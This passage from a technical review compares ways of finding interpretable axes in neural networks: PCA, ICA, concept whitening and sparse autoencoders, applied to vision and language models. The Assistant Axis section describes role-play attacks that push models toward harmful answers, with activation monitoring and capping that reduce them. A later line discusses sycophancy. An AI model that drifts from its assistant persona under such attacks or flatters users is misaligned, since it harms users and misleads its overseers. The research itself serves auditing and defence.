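Dey and colleagues also changed the network's basis, aiming to find tuning dimensions automatically. In neuroscience, a tuning dimension is a stimulus property, such as the angle of an edge, that accounts for much of the variance in a group of neurons. They used InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through it, took the activation at one random position in each, and fitted PCA, ICA and two other methods to these activations. Along each resulting axis they chose 32 evenly spaced points, converted them back into activations, and optimised an image to reproduce each one. The images show what happens as an activation moves along the axis's writing direction.

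They first tried this on an artificial layer of 28 Gabor filters, each of which responds to stripes of a particular frequency, angle and phase (the position of the light and dark bands). ICA recovered all three properties. PCA recovered frequency and phase but missed angle, perhaps because its axes have to be perpendicular. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which builds activations by adding parts that are never negative, recovered none of the three. Locally linear embedding, a nonlinear method, also recovered none.

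Even a known property need not lie along one straight axis. If stripes have phase φ, a filter tuned to phase ψ responds roughly in proportion to

cos(φ − ψ) = cos φ cos ψ + sin φ sin ψ

As φ changes, the layer's activation therefore moves around an ellipse. A single axis can show only a change from one phase to its opposite. Along the ICA axis for phase in InceptionV1's first layer, for example, dark-to-light edges turn into light-to-dark ones.

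Dey and colleagues listed seven dimensions they expected to find in InceptionV1, based on an earlier manual classification of its neurons. These were frequency, angle, phase and four colour contrasts (green–purple, orange–blue, green–red and blue–red). With 16 components each, ICA found all seven in both of the first two layers, while PCA missed frequency and green–red in the first layer and green–red in the second.

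PCA and ICA described the same 16-dimensional part of activation space, because the scikit-learn version of ICA that Dey and colleagues used keeps only the top 16 principal components when it whitens the data. The difference between the methods therefore comes from their choice of axes within that space, and ICA's axes matched the list better.

The result is encouraging for ICA, but the evidence is fairly weak. Dey and colleagues judged the matches by eye, knowing what they hoped to see, and they acknowledge the risk of confirmation bias. Their test also did not penalize axes that matched nothing on the list. They did not extend it to deeper layers, where nobody had a clear list of what to expect and each axis would take about two minutes to interpret.

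### What a random rotation destroys

An influential early result suggested that individual neurons have no special status as axes for interpreting a deep layer. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the images that most strongly activated single neurons with the images that scored highest along random directions. The two sets looked equally meaningful, both in a network for handwritten digits and in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier.

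Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested the same idea with labelled concepts. They assembled images in which people had marked the regions that show particular colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes, 1,197 concepts in all. For each neuron, they found the threshold that it exceeds at only 0.5% of image positions and marked the regions above it. They then compared those regions with the regions for each concept:

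overlap score = area in both regions / area in either region

A neuron counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if this score exceeds 0.04, and a layer's score is the number of different concepts its neurons detect. The threshold is low, but Bau and colleagues report that networks ranked in the same order when they changed it.

They applied the test to the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. They then multiplied the layer's activations by a random rotation Q and tested the new coordinates. The number of different concepts detected fell by 80%. Smaller rotations in the same direction caused smaller losses. Yet the rotation removed no information, because the next layer could undo it.

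The central limit theorem suggests why the loss is so large. Suppose the 256 neurons were independent, had equal variance and each had an excess kurtosis of 17, like the features in the toy layer. A randomly rotated coordinate mixes all of them, and its average excess kurtosis is

17 × 3/(256 + 2) ≈ 0.2

This is close to a Gaussian. The highest values of such a coordinate come from many different combinations of neurons, so the image regions they mark are unlikely to share one concept. Real neurons are not independent, but mixing hundreds of rarely active ones should have a similar effect.

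Bau and colleagues' measure is the more demanding of the two because a detector has to match a labelled region across the whole collection of images. Almost any direction can look meaningful when judged by its top images alone. The measure misses concepts that nobody labelled, but this limitation affects neurons and rotated axes alike.

The 80% loss shows that the neurons match nameable concepts much better than a random basis does, but another basis may match them better still. A 256-dimensional rotation has 32,640 free angles, and Bau and colleagues sampled rotations at random, whereas PCA and ICA compute theirs from the data.

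### Principal components against neurons

In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components and recommended the components. They tested how fully each set of axes accounts for what a layer does (completeness), then asked people to judge the axes.

In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 neurons, 42 principal components account for 80% of the variance, while it takes the 2,782 highest-variance neurons to account for the same share. Dey and colleagues also set principal components or neurons to zero one after another, starting with those of highest variance, and measured how well AlexNet still classified ImageNet photographs. In most layers, accuracy fell faster when they removed principal components than when they removed neurons.

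Both results favour PCA partly by construction. The first k principal components always capture at least as much variance as any other k perpendicular axes, so the experiment could only measure the size of that advantage. Removing 42 components from the first fully connected layer also deletes 80% of its variance, while removing 42 neurons deletes less. A fairer ablation would remove equal amounts of variance from both bases. Completeness in this sense is also close to compression, so it doesn't show whether anyone can describe the axes.

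In a user study, Dey and colleagues showed 22 participants two versions of a row of images illustrating points along an axis, one in the correct order and one shuffled. Participants had to pick the version that changed coherently from left to right, so guessing would be right half the time. In every layer, they did better on average with principal components than with neurons. The advantage was largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

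Neurons in those fully connected layers were already known to be hard to read. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune found in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) that these neurons tend to respond to a variety of concepts. For one such neuron, the search for the image that most strongly activates it kept producing the same hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

Examples can change coherently along an axis even when the axis combines more than one concept. In the toy layer, examples along the first principal component would change steadily from "rude and cold" to "polite and hot", so a participant could easily put them in order.

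Dey and colleagues' method of choosing images may also have favoured components with high variance. For each point on an axis, they searched for the real image patches with the closest activations. A neuron is only one coordinate among thousands, so moving along its axis may shift the target too little to change which patches are closest. They also measured neurons before the nonlinearity that makes many of them inactive most of the time. The neurons that Network Dissection tested might have done better in the same study.

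The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Bau and colleagues showed that neurons match labelled concepts better than random axes do, while Dey and colleagues showed that principal components are better than neurons at producing a visible progression. The largest gains were outside the layer that Bau and colleagues rotated. Counting the labelled concepts that principal components detect would be a more direct comparison.

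### A larger study with people

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 481 people for three online experiments that compared neurons with directions from a learned dictionary. They tested 80 neurons, spread over many layers, from each of two widely used image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16.

In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or dictionary direction and nine contrast images. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the strongly activating set. As in SAEBench's automated interpretability test, the pattern has to hold for new examples.

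Colin and colleagues paired each neuron with a dictionary direction. They took the 300 images that activated the neuron most and used NMF to describe the whole layer's activations on those images with ten directions. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest of the ten, then chose example images by ranking a larger set along it. They also compared how much the paired neurons and directions influenced the classifier's output. They found no significant difference in ResNet50, but the dictionary directions had slightly more influence in VGG16.

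Colin and colleagues traced a flaw in their first experiment to earlier studies of this kind. If the strongly activating images all show fish and the contrast images show dogs, a participant can choose the new image with a fish without noticing what the neuron responds to. In the other two experiments, they therefore looked for contrast images from the same categories as the activating ones.

| Experiment | Network | Correct with neurons | Correct with dictionary |
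|---|---|---|---|
| I, ordinary contrast images | ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| II, matched categories | ResNet50 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| III, matched categories | VGG16 | 77.1% | 81.5% |

Guessing gives a score of 50%. If people either saw the pattern or guessed, the scores in the second experiment imply that they saw it in about 52% of trials with neurons and 70% with dictionary directions. The advantage of dictionary directions grew when matching made the shortcut harder to use, which suggests that the shortcut had reduced the measured difference. However, Colin and colleagues checked the trials by hand and concluded that matching had only partly solved the problem.

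Dictionary directions were easier to recognise in deeper layers of both networks, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.38 between depth and accuracy, while neurons showed no reliable trend. ResNet50 and VGG16 seemed about equally readable when judged by their neurons, but ResNet50 seemed more readable when judged by its dictionary directions. Those directions were spread over more neurons than VGG16's, so judging ResNet50 one neuron at a time may have understated how readable it was.

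This is the best evidence from human participants that neurons in vision networks often mix patterns that other directions separate, but it doesn't show that a rotation would separate them. A rotation needs perpendicular axes and must use the same ones for every image. The ten NMF directions need not be perpendicular, and Colin and colleagues fitted a new set for each neuron, on images chosen based on that neuron's responses. NMF recovered none of the known dimensions of the Gabor filters, so its success here may not carry over to other layers or tests.

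### Choosing the rotation with labelled examples

People use PCA, ICA and NMF to look for meaningful axes without specifying any concepts in advance. Whitening leaves the choice of rotation free, so someone who knows which concepts matter can use them to choose it. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) do this during training in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*.

Their module replaces batch normalisation, a common step that gives each channel a standard mean and variance. Bau and colleagues had found that adding batch normalisation to AlexNet reduced the number of concept detectors, although accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. They suspected that batch normalisation acts like whitening and so lets training rotate the axes easily. But batch normalisation rescales the channels without decorrelating them, as Chen and colleagues point out, so the AlexNet result is at most indirect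 evidence about whitening.

Concept whitening decorrelates the channels too, and then applies a rotation:

z = QᵀW(x − μ)

Here W is a whitening matrix and the columns of Q are the new axes. For each concept j, the researcher supplies example images, and m_j is the average of their whitened activations. The module looks for perpendicular axes q_j of length one that maximise

q₁ᵀm₁ + q₂ᵀm₂ + … + q_kᵀm_k

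For a single concept, the best axis points along m₁, the concept's average activation. Because the axes must be perpendicular, they may not line up exactly with the average activations of several concepts. For example, if two average activations have the same length and are 60 degrees apart, the best axes are each off by 15 degrees.

For most of training, the network learns its ordinary task while Q stays fixed. After every 20 batches, the concept images are used to update Q. The network can therefore adapt to the axes, whereas PCA and ICA are applied to a network that is already trained. Chen and colleagues started from trained networks and needed only one further pass through the data.

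Chen and colleagues added the module to four networks that classify scenes, using three random concepts at a time from a set of 80 kinds of object. Accuracy changed by no more than 0.6 percentage points in any network and rose slightly in two.

Concept whitening also made activations for different concepts less similar. In an experiment with seven concepts, Chen and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between activations for images of different concepts, relative to the similarity within each concept. The average ratio was 0.94 in an ordinary network and 0.35 with concept whitening. A network trained to classify the concepts along chosen axes, but without whitening, did not separate them well. The comparison with the ordinary network doesn't isolate the effect of decorrelation, though, because the whitening module also subtracts the mean, and a large shared mean would make all activations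 look similar.

An axis may not respond to the concept it is labelled with. When Chen and colleagues put the module in the sixteenth layer of ResNet18, the ten highest-scoring images on the "airplane" axis all showed airplanes. In the second layer, the axis with the same label favoured white or grey objects against blue backgrounds. Early layers cannot recognise an airplane, so the module aligned the axis with the closest feature they could represent. An auditor therefore still has to check what each axis responds to, because the label only shows which concept the researchers chose for it.

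The labels also determine only as many axes as there are concepts. In a 512-channel layer, fixing seven axes leaves the other 505 undetermined, and with them 127,260 of the rotation's 130,816 free angles. Concept whitening can help an auditor follow a known concept through the network, but like sparse probing, it requires labelled examples.

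## What do the principal components of a language model show?

In the Kodak photographs, the leading principal axis is close to brightness and holds 91% of the variance. In the middle layers of ten language models, the leading axis held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance (Delisle and Tan, 2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*). But this axis mainly separates a few tokens with enormous activations from all the others, and it reveals almost nothing about the text. PCA can still find a meaningful leading axis in a language model if researchers choose inputs that differ mainly in one way.

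### A few tokens with enormous values

For a handful of tokens, a few coordinates of the residual stream reach values several orders of magnitude above the usual range. Researchers call these values massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how they arise in the Llama and Qwen model families. One or two early blocks add the extreme values to the residual stream. Because each later block only adds to the stream, the values persist until one or a few blocks near the end add values of nearly equal size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 blocks counting attention and MLP blocks separately, the fourth block adds the values and the 62nd cancels them.

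The affected coordinates rise together in nearly fixed ratios, so the resulting vectors are almost the same whatever the text. Sun and colleagues compare them to built-in parameters of the model. Massive activations often coincide with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention although they carry little meaning. The sink is typically the first token of the text. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that sinks emerge in the layer immediately after the one that produces the massive activations. Sun and colleagues could suppress either phenomenon by changing the architecture or training, without making the model worse at predicting text. Massive activations are therefore a by-product of common design choices rather than a requirement of language modelling.

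A few tokens can dominate the variance because variance depends on squared distances. Suppose one token in 100 lies 50 units away from the rest in a single direction, and all other variation has a total variance of 1. The outlying tokens contribute 0.01 × 0.99 × 50² = 24.75, so their direction holds 24.75/25.75, or 96%, of the variance and is the first principal component.

The first component's share rises and falls with depth, much as the massive activations do. In Pythia-160M, a small research model, Delisle and Tan measured a share of 10% after the first layer, 93% after the fourth and 6% after the final normalisation. In untrained copies of the model, it stayed near 4 or 5% throughout.

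### What the first component measures

Delisle and Tan recomputed the first component's share after leaving out the first token of each text:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In GPT-2 and Llama, the first component's dominance comes almost entirely from one position. In Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, later tokens also have extreme values. In Gemma-2-2B, the dominance comes from the special marker that normally opens each text. Leaving special tokens out of the calculation cuts the first component's share from 77% to 15%, and running the model without the marker cuts it to 9%.

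The component also contains little information about content. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on four tasks covering sentiment, news topics and emotions. Average accuracy in the eight models they tested was between 79% and 86% with the full activations, and between 38% and 40% with the first component alone. Random guessing would give about 35%. Removing the component from the full activations changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

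Yet the models depend on the first component. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's value on it with the average over all tokens, the prediction error (cross-entropy, in nats per token) rose from 3.93 to 4.73 in GPT-2, from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B. When they instead used the average for the token's position in the text, the increase almost disappeared in GPT-2 and Llama. Those two models evidently need a large value at the first position, but it can be the same for every text. In Qwen the error was still 4.44, probably because the positions of its other extreme tokens vary.

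The equivalent in photographs would be a very bright calibration mark in the same corner of every picture. PCA would find the mark before brightness, and a machine might rely on it, but the mark would not help anyone describe the pictures.

### How the first component distorts sparse autoencoders

Delisle and Tan studied this component because it undermines two common ways of evaluating SAEs. They trained TopK SAEs from several random starting points. These SAEs keep the 64 largest latents for each token and set the rest to zero.

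One common evaluation uses the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the total variance. If the first component holds a share w of the variance, then

FVU = w × (FVU along the first component) + (1 − w) × (FVU outside it)

The SAEs reconstructed the first component almost perfectly, so the first term was close to zero and the FVU outside the component was about 1/(1 − w) times the reported figure. This factor is about 890 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Its SAEs left 0.04% of the total variance unexplained, but 33% of the variance outside the first component.

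The other evaluation ranks latents by how much the model's predictions worsen when an experimenter sets each one to zero. If the ranking reflected the model's own features, the highest-ranked latents should reappear in every training run. But in five of the models, on average, between 43.5 and 48 of the top 50 latents had no close match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of a random 50.

The reason is that a TopK SAE can rebuild a large value a along a direction v in infinitely many ways. It can use one latent that writes along v. Or it can use two latents that write at 60 degrees on either side of v, each with the value a:

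a(0.5v + 0.87u) + a(0.5v − 0.87u) = av

Here u is any direction perpendicular to v. The two latents' parts along u cancel, so the reconstruction is exact for every u, and different training runs end up with different u. Setting one of the latents to zero removes half of the large value and leaves an error of 0.87a along u. Because a is enormous, the damage is too, and the latent appears vital even though u was arbitrary.

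The standard SAE penalises the total size of its latents, so it favours the single aligned latent, with a total of a, over the pair, with a total of 2a. Delisle and Tan found that 95 to 100% of the top 50 latents in such SAEs recurred between runs.

For TopK SAEs they propose a bypass. Let x be an activation with the mean subtracted and v₁ the first principal axis, with length one. The bypass SAE learns to rebuild

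x − (v₁ᵀx)v₁

and the program then adds (v₁ᵀx)v₁ and the mean back, so the language model still receives the value it needs. In the models where the top latents had been unusually unstable, the proportion that recurred rose from between 4% and 39.5% to between 73% and 99.5%. Reconstruction error outside the first component fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by no more than 5% in the other models.

The evidence that the bypass makes latents more useful to an auditor is less clear. With the bypass, written descriptions of the 100 top-ranked latents predicted their activity better in five models but worse in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy in sparse probing with 20 latents changed by less than one percentage point. Delisle and Tan also tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five of the top 50 latents. The success rate rose from zero to 37.5% in Pythia-1.4B,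 but only to 7% in GPT-2 and 2% in Qwen. They got similar results without retraining by taking an existing SAE and excluding latents noticeably aligned with the first component from the ranking.

### How well the other components compress

PCA might still describe the remaining activations efficiently after the first component is removed. Delisle and Tan compared four methods that each used 64 coefficients outside that component. Fixed PCA used the next 64 principal components for every token. Adaptive PCA chose the 64 components with the largest values for each token. The table gives the fraction of variance outside the first component that each method left unexplained.

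| Model | Fixed PCA | Adaptive PCA | Standard TopK SAE | Bypass SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The order was the same in the three smaller Pythia models. No fixed set of 64 perpendicular axes can capture more variance than PCA does, so the large errors in the first column mean that the activations spread over many more than 64 dimensions. Adaptive PCA does better because different tokens vary along different components. The SAEs do better still, with four times as many directions as coordinates and no requirement that the directions be perpendicular.

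Comparing methods by their number of coefficients somewhat favors the SAEs, because an encoder must also record which coefficients it used. For GPT-2, identifying 64 latents out of 3,072 takes about 445 bits per token, while identifying 64 components out of 768 takes about 314. Fixed PCA needs no such bits because it uses the same components for every token. The table therefore doesn't rank the methods by file size. It is better evidence of whether a short list of active coordinates can describe a token, a question closer to auditing, and principal components do poorly on that measure.

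### Which components people can describe

In 2023, researchers scored how readable the principal components of an MLP layer in Pythia-70M were. GPT-4 described each component from five passages that activated it strongly, and GPT-3.5 used the description to predict the component's value at each token. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual values. Roughly the first 30 of the 2,048 components were highly readable, but the later ones tested were no more readable than single neurons. This may be because many later components have similar variances, which leaves their directions poorly determined. The researchers scored at most 150 directions per method, starting with the leading components for PCA, so most of the 2,048 went untested.

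The same experiments exposed a weakness in the scoring. Activations along some residual-stream directions stay high throughout a passage, such as one full of numbers. The description "numbers" distinguishes that passage from a random one, which raises the correlation, but it may predict none of the variation within the passage.

Newer tests also rank PCA low. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used a similar correlation score on MLP activations in two Gemma-2 models as they recalled facts. In the 9-billion-parameter model, SAE latents scored about 0.64, roughly twice the score of ICA, the next best method. PCA scored lower still. Liu and Han likewise found that PCA consistently trailed ICA in sparse probing. SAEs may do better in description tests partly because their latents are zero on most tokens, which makes their activity easier to predict. In the 2023 experiments,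 however, adding a similar threshold to neurons and random directions raised their scores only slightly, if at all.

### Choosing the data: the Assistant Axis

These tests all applied PCA to activations from broad collections of text. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, instead built a dataset that varied mainly in the character the model was playing. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, all trained to act as helpful assistants.

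Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to help list 275 roles, including consultants, jesters and ghosts. Each role had five sets of instructions, and each model answered the same 240 questions under every set, giving 1,200 responses per role. Another model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the middle-layer activations separately for full and partial role-play. They then ran PCA on the resulting 377 to 463 vectors per model.

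The first component had a clear meaning in all three models, with characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The roles' positions along it correlated at more than 0.92 between every pair of models. Lu and colleagues also measured the position of the models' default assistant character, which they had left out of the PCA. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme roles, it was 0.03 from one end of the first component and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine.

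Later components were less consistent across models. In Qwen and Llama, the second ran roughly from collective beings, such as swarms, to individuals, but in Gemma from informal to systematic roles. Lu and colleagues put question marks beside their labels for the third.

The design explains why the first component concerns characters. An activation in this experiment can be written as

activation = overall mean + effect of role + effect of question + everything else

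Every role answered the same questions, so the questions affect each role's average almost equally, and PCA removes this shared effect by subtracting the mean. Massive activations should also have little influence, because they barely change between texts and because Lu and colleagues averaged only over the response, which excludes the first token of the prompt.

Averaging removes most of the remaining variation. If everything else contributed 100 times as much variance as role does to individual responses, role would account for only about 1% of the total. In averages of 1,200 independent responses, the variance from everything else would fall to 100/1,200, or about 0.08 times that from role, so role would account for 92%. The PCA calculation is the same in both cases, but by averaging, the researchers have made role the largest source of variation.

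The components found from the role vectors together accounted for only 19 to 34% of the activation variance in 18,777 assistant responses to real users. Lu and colleagues suggest that much of the remainder reflects the responses' content and syntax.

The first component also depends on the list of roles. A list with only professions might well produce a different first component from one that includes ghosts and leviathans. Lu and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the procedure with 240 character traits. The first component again contrasted assistant-like traits, such as methodical and calm, with traits such as flippant and bitter, although Claude Sonnet 4 helped write both lists.

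They also ran the role-playing responses through the base version of Gemma, which had not been trained as an assistant. The first component had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the original one, which suggests that the axis existed at least partly before assistant training. But the base model was given the same responses, so the similarity does not show that it would produce the same range of characters by itself.

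Lu and colleagues defined their final measure, the Assistant Axis, as the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for fully played roles. They recommend this difference over the first component because the first component may not track the assistant in every model. The cosine similarity between the two directions exceeded 0.71 in the middle layer of each model, so they were less than about 45 degrees apart.

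This axis was useful for monitoring and intervention. The further a model was from the assistant end in one reply, the higher the rate of harmful answers tended to be in the next, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Preventing activations from moving too far from that end cut harmful responses to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without reducing performance on four tests of ability. PCA helped researchers notice the axis, but they had already decided to study characters and collected hundreds of them.

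Principal components can be mixed even when the dataset is chosen for the behaviour being studied. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (2026) applies PCA to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It interprets the top ten components by the words each direction makes a model more likely to produce. One end favoured words of reasoning and precision in all three models, while the other favoured words of agreement, such as "indeed" and "truly", alongside fragments of code with no apparent connection to sycophancy.

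## Does seeking independence give clearer features?

ICA gives clearer axes than PCA for word meanings, and people can label most of the components it finds in language models. It is less certain that non-Gaussian components are meaningful. The most non-Gaussian components in a language model tend to detect single words, which an auditor could find by searching the text.

### Word embeddings

A word embedding represents a word by the same list of numbers wherever the word appears. In *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) applied ICA to embeddings with 300 coordinates and named each axis after the word with the highest score on it. For most words, a few axes give a rough description. For example, "Ferrari" scores high on the "cars" and "italian" axes, and "Kurosawa" scores high on "film" and "japanese".

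The test for comparing methods adds an unrelated word to the top five words on each axis. The score is the intruder's distance from the five words relative to the distances among the five, so a score near 1 means that the intruder doesn't stand out. ICA scored 1.57, varimax (an older method that finds simple axes by rotation) 1.26, PCA 1.13 and symmetric whitening 1.04. In this experiment ICA, PCA and symmetric whitening all produced whitened coordinates, so ICA's gain in readability over the other two comes from information that covariances leave out.

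The axes also recur across languages. Yamagiwa and colleagues fitted ICA separately to embeddings for seven languages, including English, Arabic and Japanese, then matched the axes using translated words. Every language had axes for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants and meals. PCA axes matched much less well under the same procedure, so the matching step alone does not explain the result. ICA axes also matched between English word embeddings and BERT, an early transformer whose embeddings depend on context.

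In a translation test using matched ICA axes, the top candidate for an English word was the correct translation 19% of the time, averaged over five languages. The figure was below 1% for PCA and 85% for a linear map fitted to known translations. ICA therefore recovers some of the structure the languages share but misses much of it. Distorting each language's embeddings with a different random rotation and rescaling hardly changed ICA's accuracy, as the theory predicts, because the distorted embeddings are still linear mixtures of the same sources.

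### Making ICA work on a language model

Language models proved harder to analyse this way. Hoagy Cunningham, Robert Huben and colleagues used ICA as a baseline in early work on SAEs, and found the SAE latents easier to interpret. But Liu and Han point out that the baseline used an unoptimised program from scikit-learn, a general-purpose Python library. On a language model's activations, such a program can be slow, fail to converge for many layers and return few usable components.

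Their own method, ICA Lens, starts with a million activations from each layer, sampled at random positions in a collection of texts. They applied it to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. The first step divides every activation by its length:

x̃ = x / ‖x‖

Scaling each activation to length one limits the influence of tokens with massive activations. Two vectors of length one are never more than 2 apart, so a handful of tokens can no longer lie hundreds of units from the rest. However, the scores then don't depend on the activation's original length. Applied to pixels, this step would give a dark beige and a bright beige the same coordinates. ICA Lens is therefore a linear change of basis only for the normalised activations.

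The program then subtracts the mean, whitens the result and applies FastICA, an ICA algorithm that adjusts the axes in rounds until they stop moving. The usual rule accepts a layer only when every axis has settled, so a few oscillating axes among hundreds or thousands can cause the program to reject the whole layer. Liu and Han also accept a layer when 95% of its axes have settled, and flag the others as unstable. If a layer fails this test too, the program halves the number of components and tries again. Standard FastICA reduces the number of components by keeping only the directions with the most variance, which could discard a rare behaviour.

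The table shows how many of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers passed under each combination of normalisation and acceptance rule.

| Activations used | Raw, all axes settled | Normalised, all axes settled | Raw, 95% rule | Normalised, 95% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million activations, normalisation alone raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 8, and also using a more lenient definition of success raised it to 10. With 100,000 activations, normalisation did not change the number under either definition, so its benefit varies with the sample.

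A settled axis can also result from chance in the sample. Suppose the activations were Gaussian noise in d dimensions. After whitening, a typical activation lies about √d from the centre, so an axis pointing straight at it gives it a score of about √d. Among n activations, that score adds about d²/n to the average fourth power, and therefore to the kurtosis. For GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, this contribution is about 590 with 1,000 activations but 0.6 with a million. The nine layers accepted with 1,000 activations are therefore poor evidence of real structure, and the large sample matters even for layers whose axes settle with a small one.

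A later release, *ICA Lens for google/gemma-2-2b*, provides all 2,304 components for each of the model's 26 layers. Its fit leaves out the special token that starts each text, which causes Gemma's dominant first principal component. FastICA ran for exactly 50 iterations on every layer, which suggests that it stopped at a preset limit rather than when the axes had settled.

### Can people label the components?

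Liu and Han drew 50 settled components at random from each model and had expert annotators label them. Because ICA does not determine the sign of an axis, the annotators labelled the side, positive or negative, with the strongest example. An annotator looked at high-scoring examples, proposed a label, and wrote prompts that should activate the component and similar prompts that should not. For a GPT-2 component labelled "After", the score at "after" in "The puppy ran after the ball" was −22.7. Replacing "after" with "through" changed the score to 1.5.

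Of the 150 components, 142 received a label, and the annotators were highly confident in 127. A second expert tested those 127 labels with new prompts and found 121 supported and 6 partly supported. The check also made labels more precise. For example, "Scientific research, Citation" became "scientific reference-title final period".

These success rates are high, but annotators did not label random directions, principal components or SAE latents under the same procedure, so the audit cannot show how much of the success is due to ICA. The second expert also knew the original label, which makes agreement more likely. And the prompts tested clear cases, where a component should be either strongly active or quiet, so a label can pass without explaining the component's ordinary, moderate scores.

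Labelling a component is also different from understanding an activation. Liu and Han examined a paragraph that uses "bank" four times, twice for a financial institution and twice for a river's edge. GPT-2's input embedding for the word is the same each time, with components for banks and mortgages, rooms or places, and the letter B. The activations for the four uses diverge in later layers. By the eleventh layer, "bank" in a passage about sitting on a grassy bank has components for crouching or sitting, body movement and open areas, but no single component for "riverbank".

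The last "bank" means the edge of a river, but components for departments and investment are still among its strongest in the eleventh layer. This isn't a mistake by the model, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right. At this token, it has just processed a mention of a bank with counters and vaults, but not the words "of earth" that follow.

In the ninth layer, a component labelled "Financial" is among the five strongest for all four uses, including the grassy bank. An auditor who treated its presence as proof of a financial meaning would be wrong half the time. The five strongest components are also only a small part of the description, because nearly every ICA component has a nonzero score at every token, whereas most SAE latents are exactly zero.

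### Does non-Gaussian mean meaningful?

The audit contains some evidence that non-Gaussian components are easier to label. Ten of the 150 components had an excess kurtosis below 1.5, so they were close to Gaussian by this measure. Only one of them received a high-confidence label, compared with 126 of the other 140. The ten are a small, informal control group, but the difference is large.

High kurtosis still does not guarantee a clear feature. A Gemma component with a kurtosis of 75 responded to apostrophes in a pattern that the annotators could not identify. A Qwen component with a kurtosis of 184 seemed to respond to a memorised string of code, but confidence in its label was low.

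Kurtosis also favours a particular kind of component. Liu and Han measured how much text each component needs. They took examples that activate it strongly, kept only the last token, and added back preceding tokens one at a time until the component ranked among the 15 strongest again, with the same sign. The component's effective receptive field is the average number of tokens needed, capped at 11. A word detector needs one token, while a component that responds to a repeated heading may need many.

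In all three models, components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. Among the audited Gemma components with high-confidence labels, 16 needed only the token itself and had a median kurtosis of about 43. Another 14 needed an average of at least four tokens and had a median of about 8. The first group includes detectors for "have", "array" and "data", and the second includes detectors for immigration policy, accusations of bad behaviour and references back to one of two alternatives.

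Part of the reason is that rarely active components have high kurtosis. The "After" component has a kurtosis of 298, which an on-off feature like those in the toy layer would have if it were active at about one token in 301. Mixing two such independent features equally would halve the kurtosis to 149, still far above that of most components for topics or constructions. A mixture of two rare words can therefore look more non-Gaussian than a single broad concept, so a high score for one axis does not show that the axis tracks one concept. ICA's theorem avoids this problem when its assumptions hold, because it compares whole sets of axes.

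Ease of labelling has a similar bias. The highest-scoring examples of a word detector all contain the word, so it is easy to describe, but those of a context-dependent component may have little in common at the token itself. Liu and Han suggest that this helps explain why early SAE work found that automated descriptions were better for latents with high kurtosis, although they note that their evidence is only correlational.

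The easily labelled components are often the least useful for an audit, because they detect things anyone can see by reading the text, such as the word "after". A behaviour such as flattering users is likely to depend on much more context, so its component might have lower kurtosis and be harder to describe. ICA Lens finds context-dependent components, most commonly in the middle layers. Of the 150 components in its audit, the annotators classed 54 as mainly about words, 33 as phrases and 11 as surface form, such as a first letter. Most of the rest concerned sentences, longer contexts or broad topics. A success rate for the whole sample is therefore weak evidence about the components an auditor would care about most.

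### ICA beside sparse autoencoders

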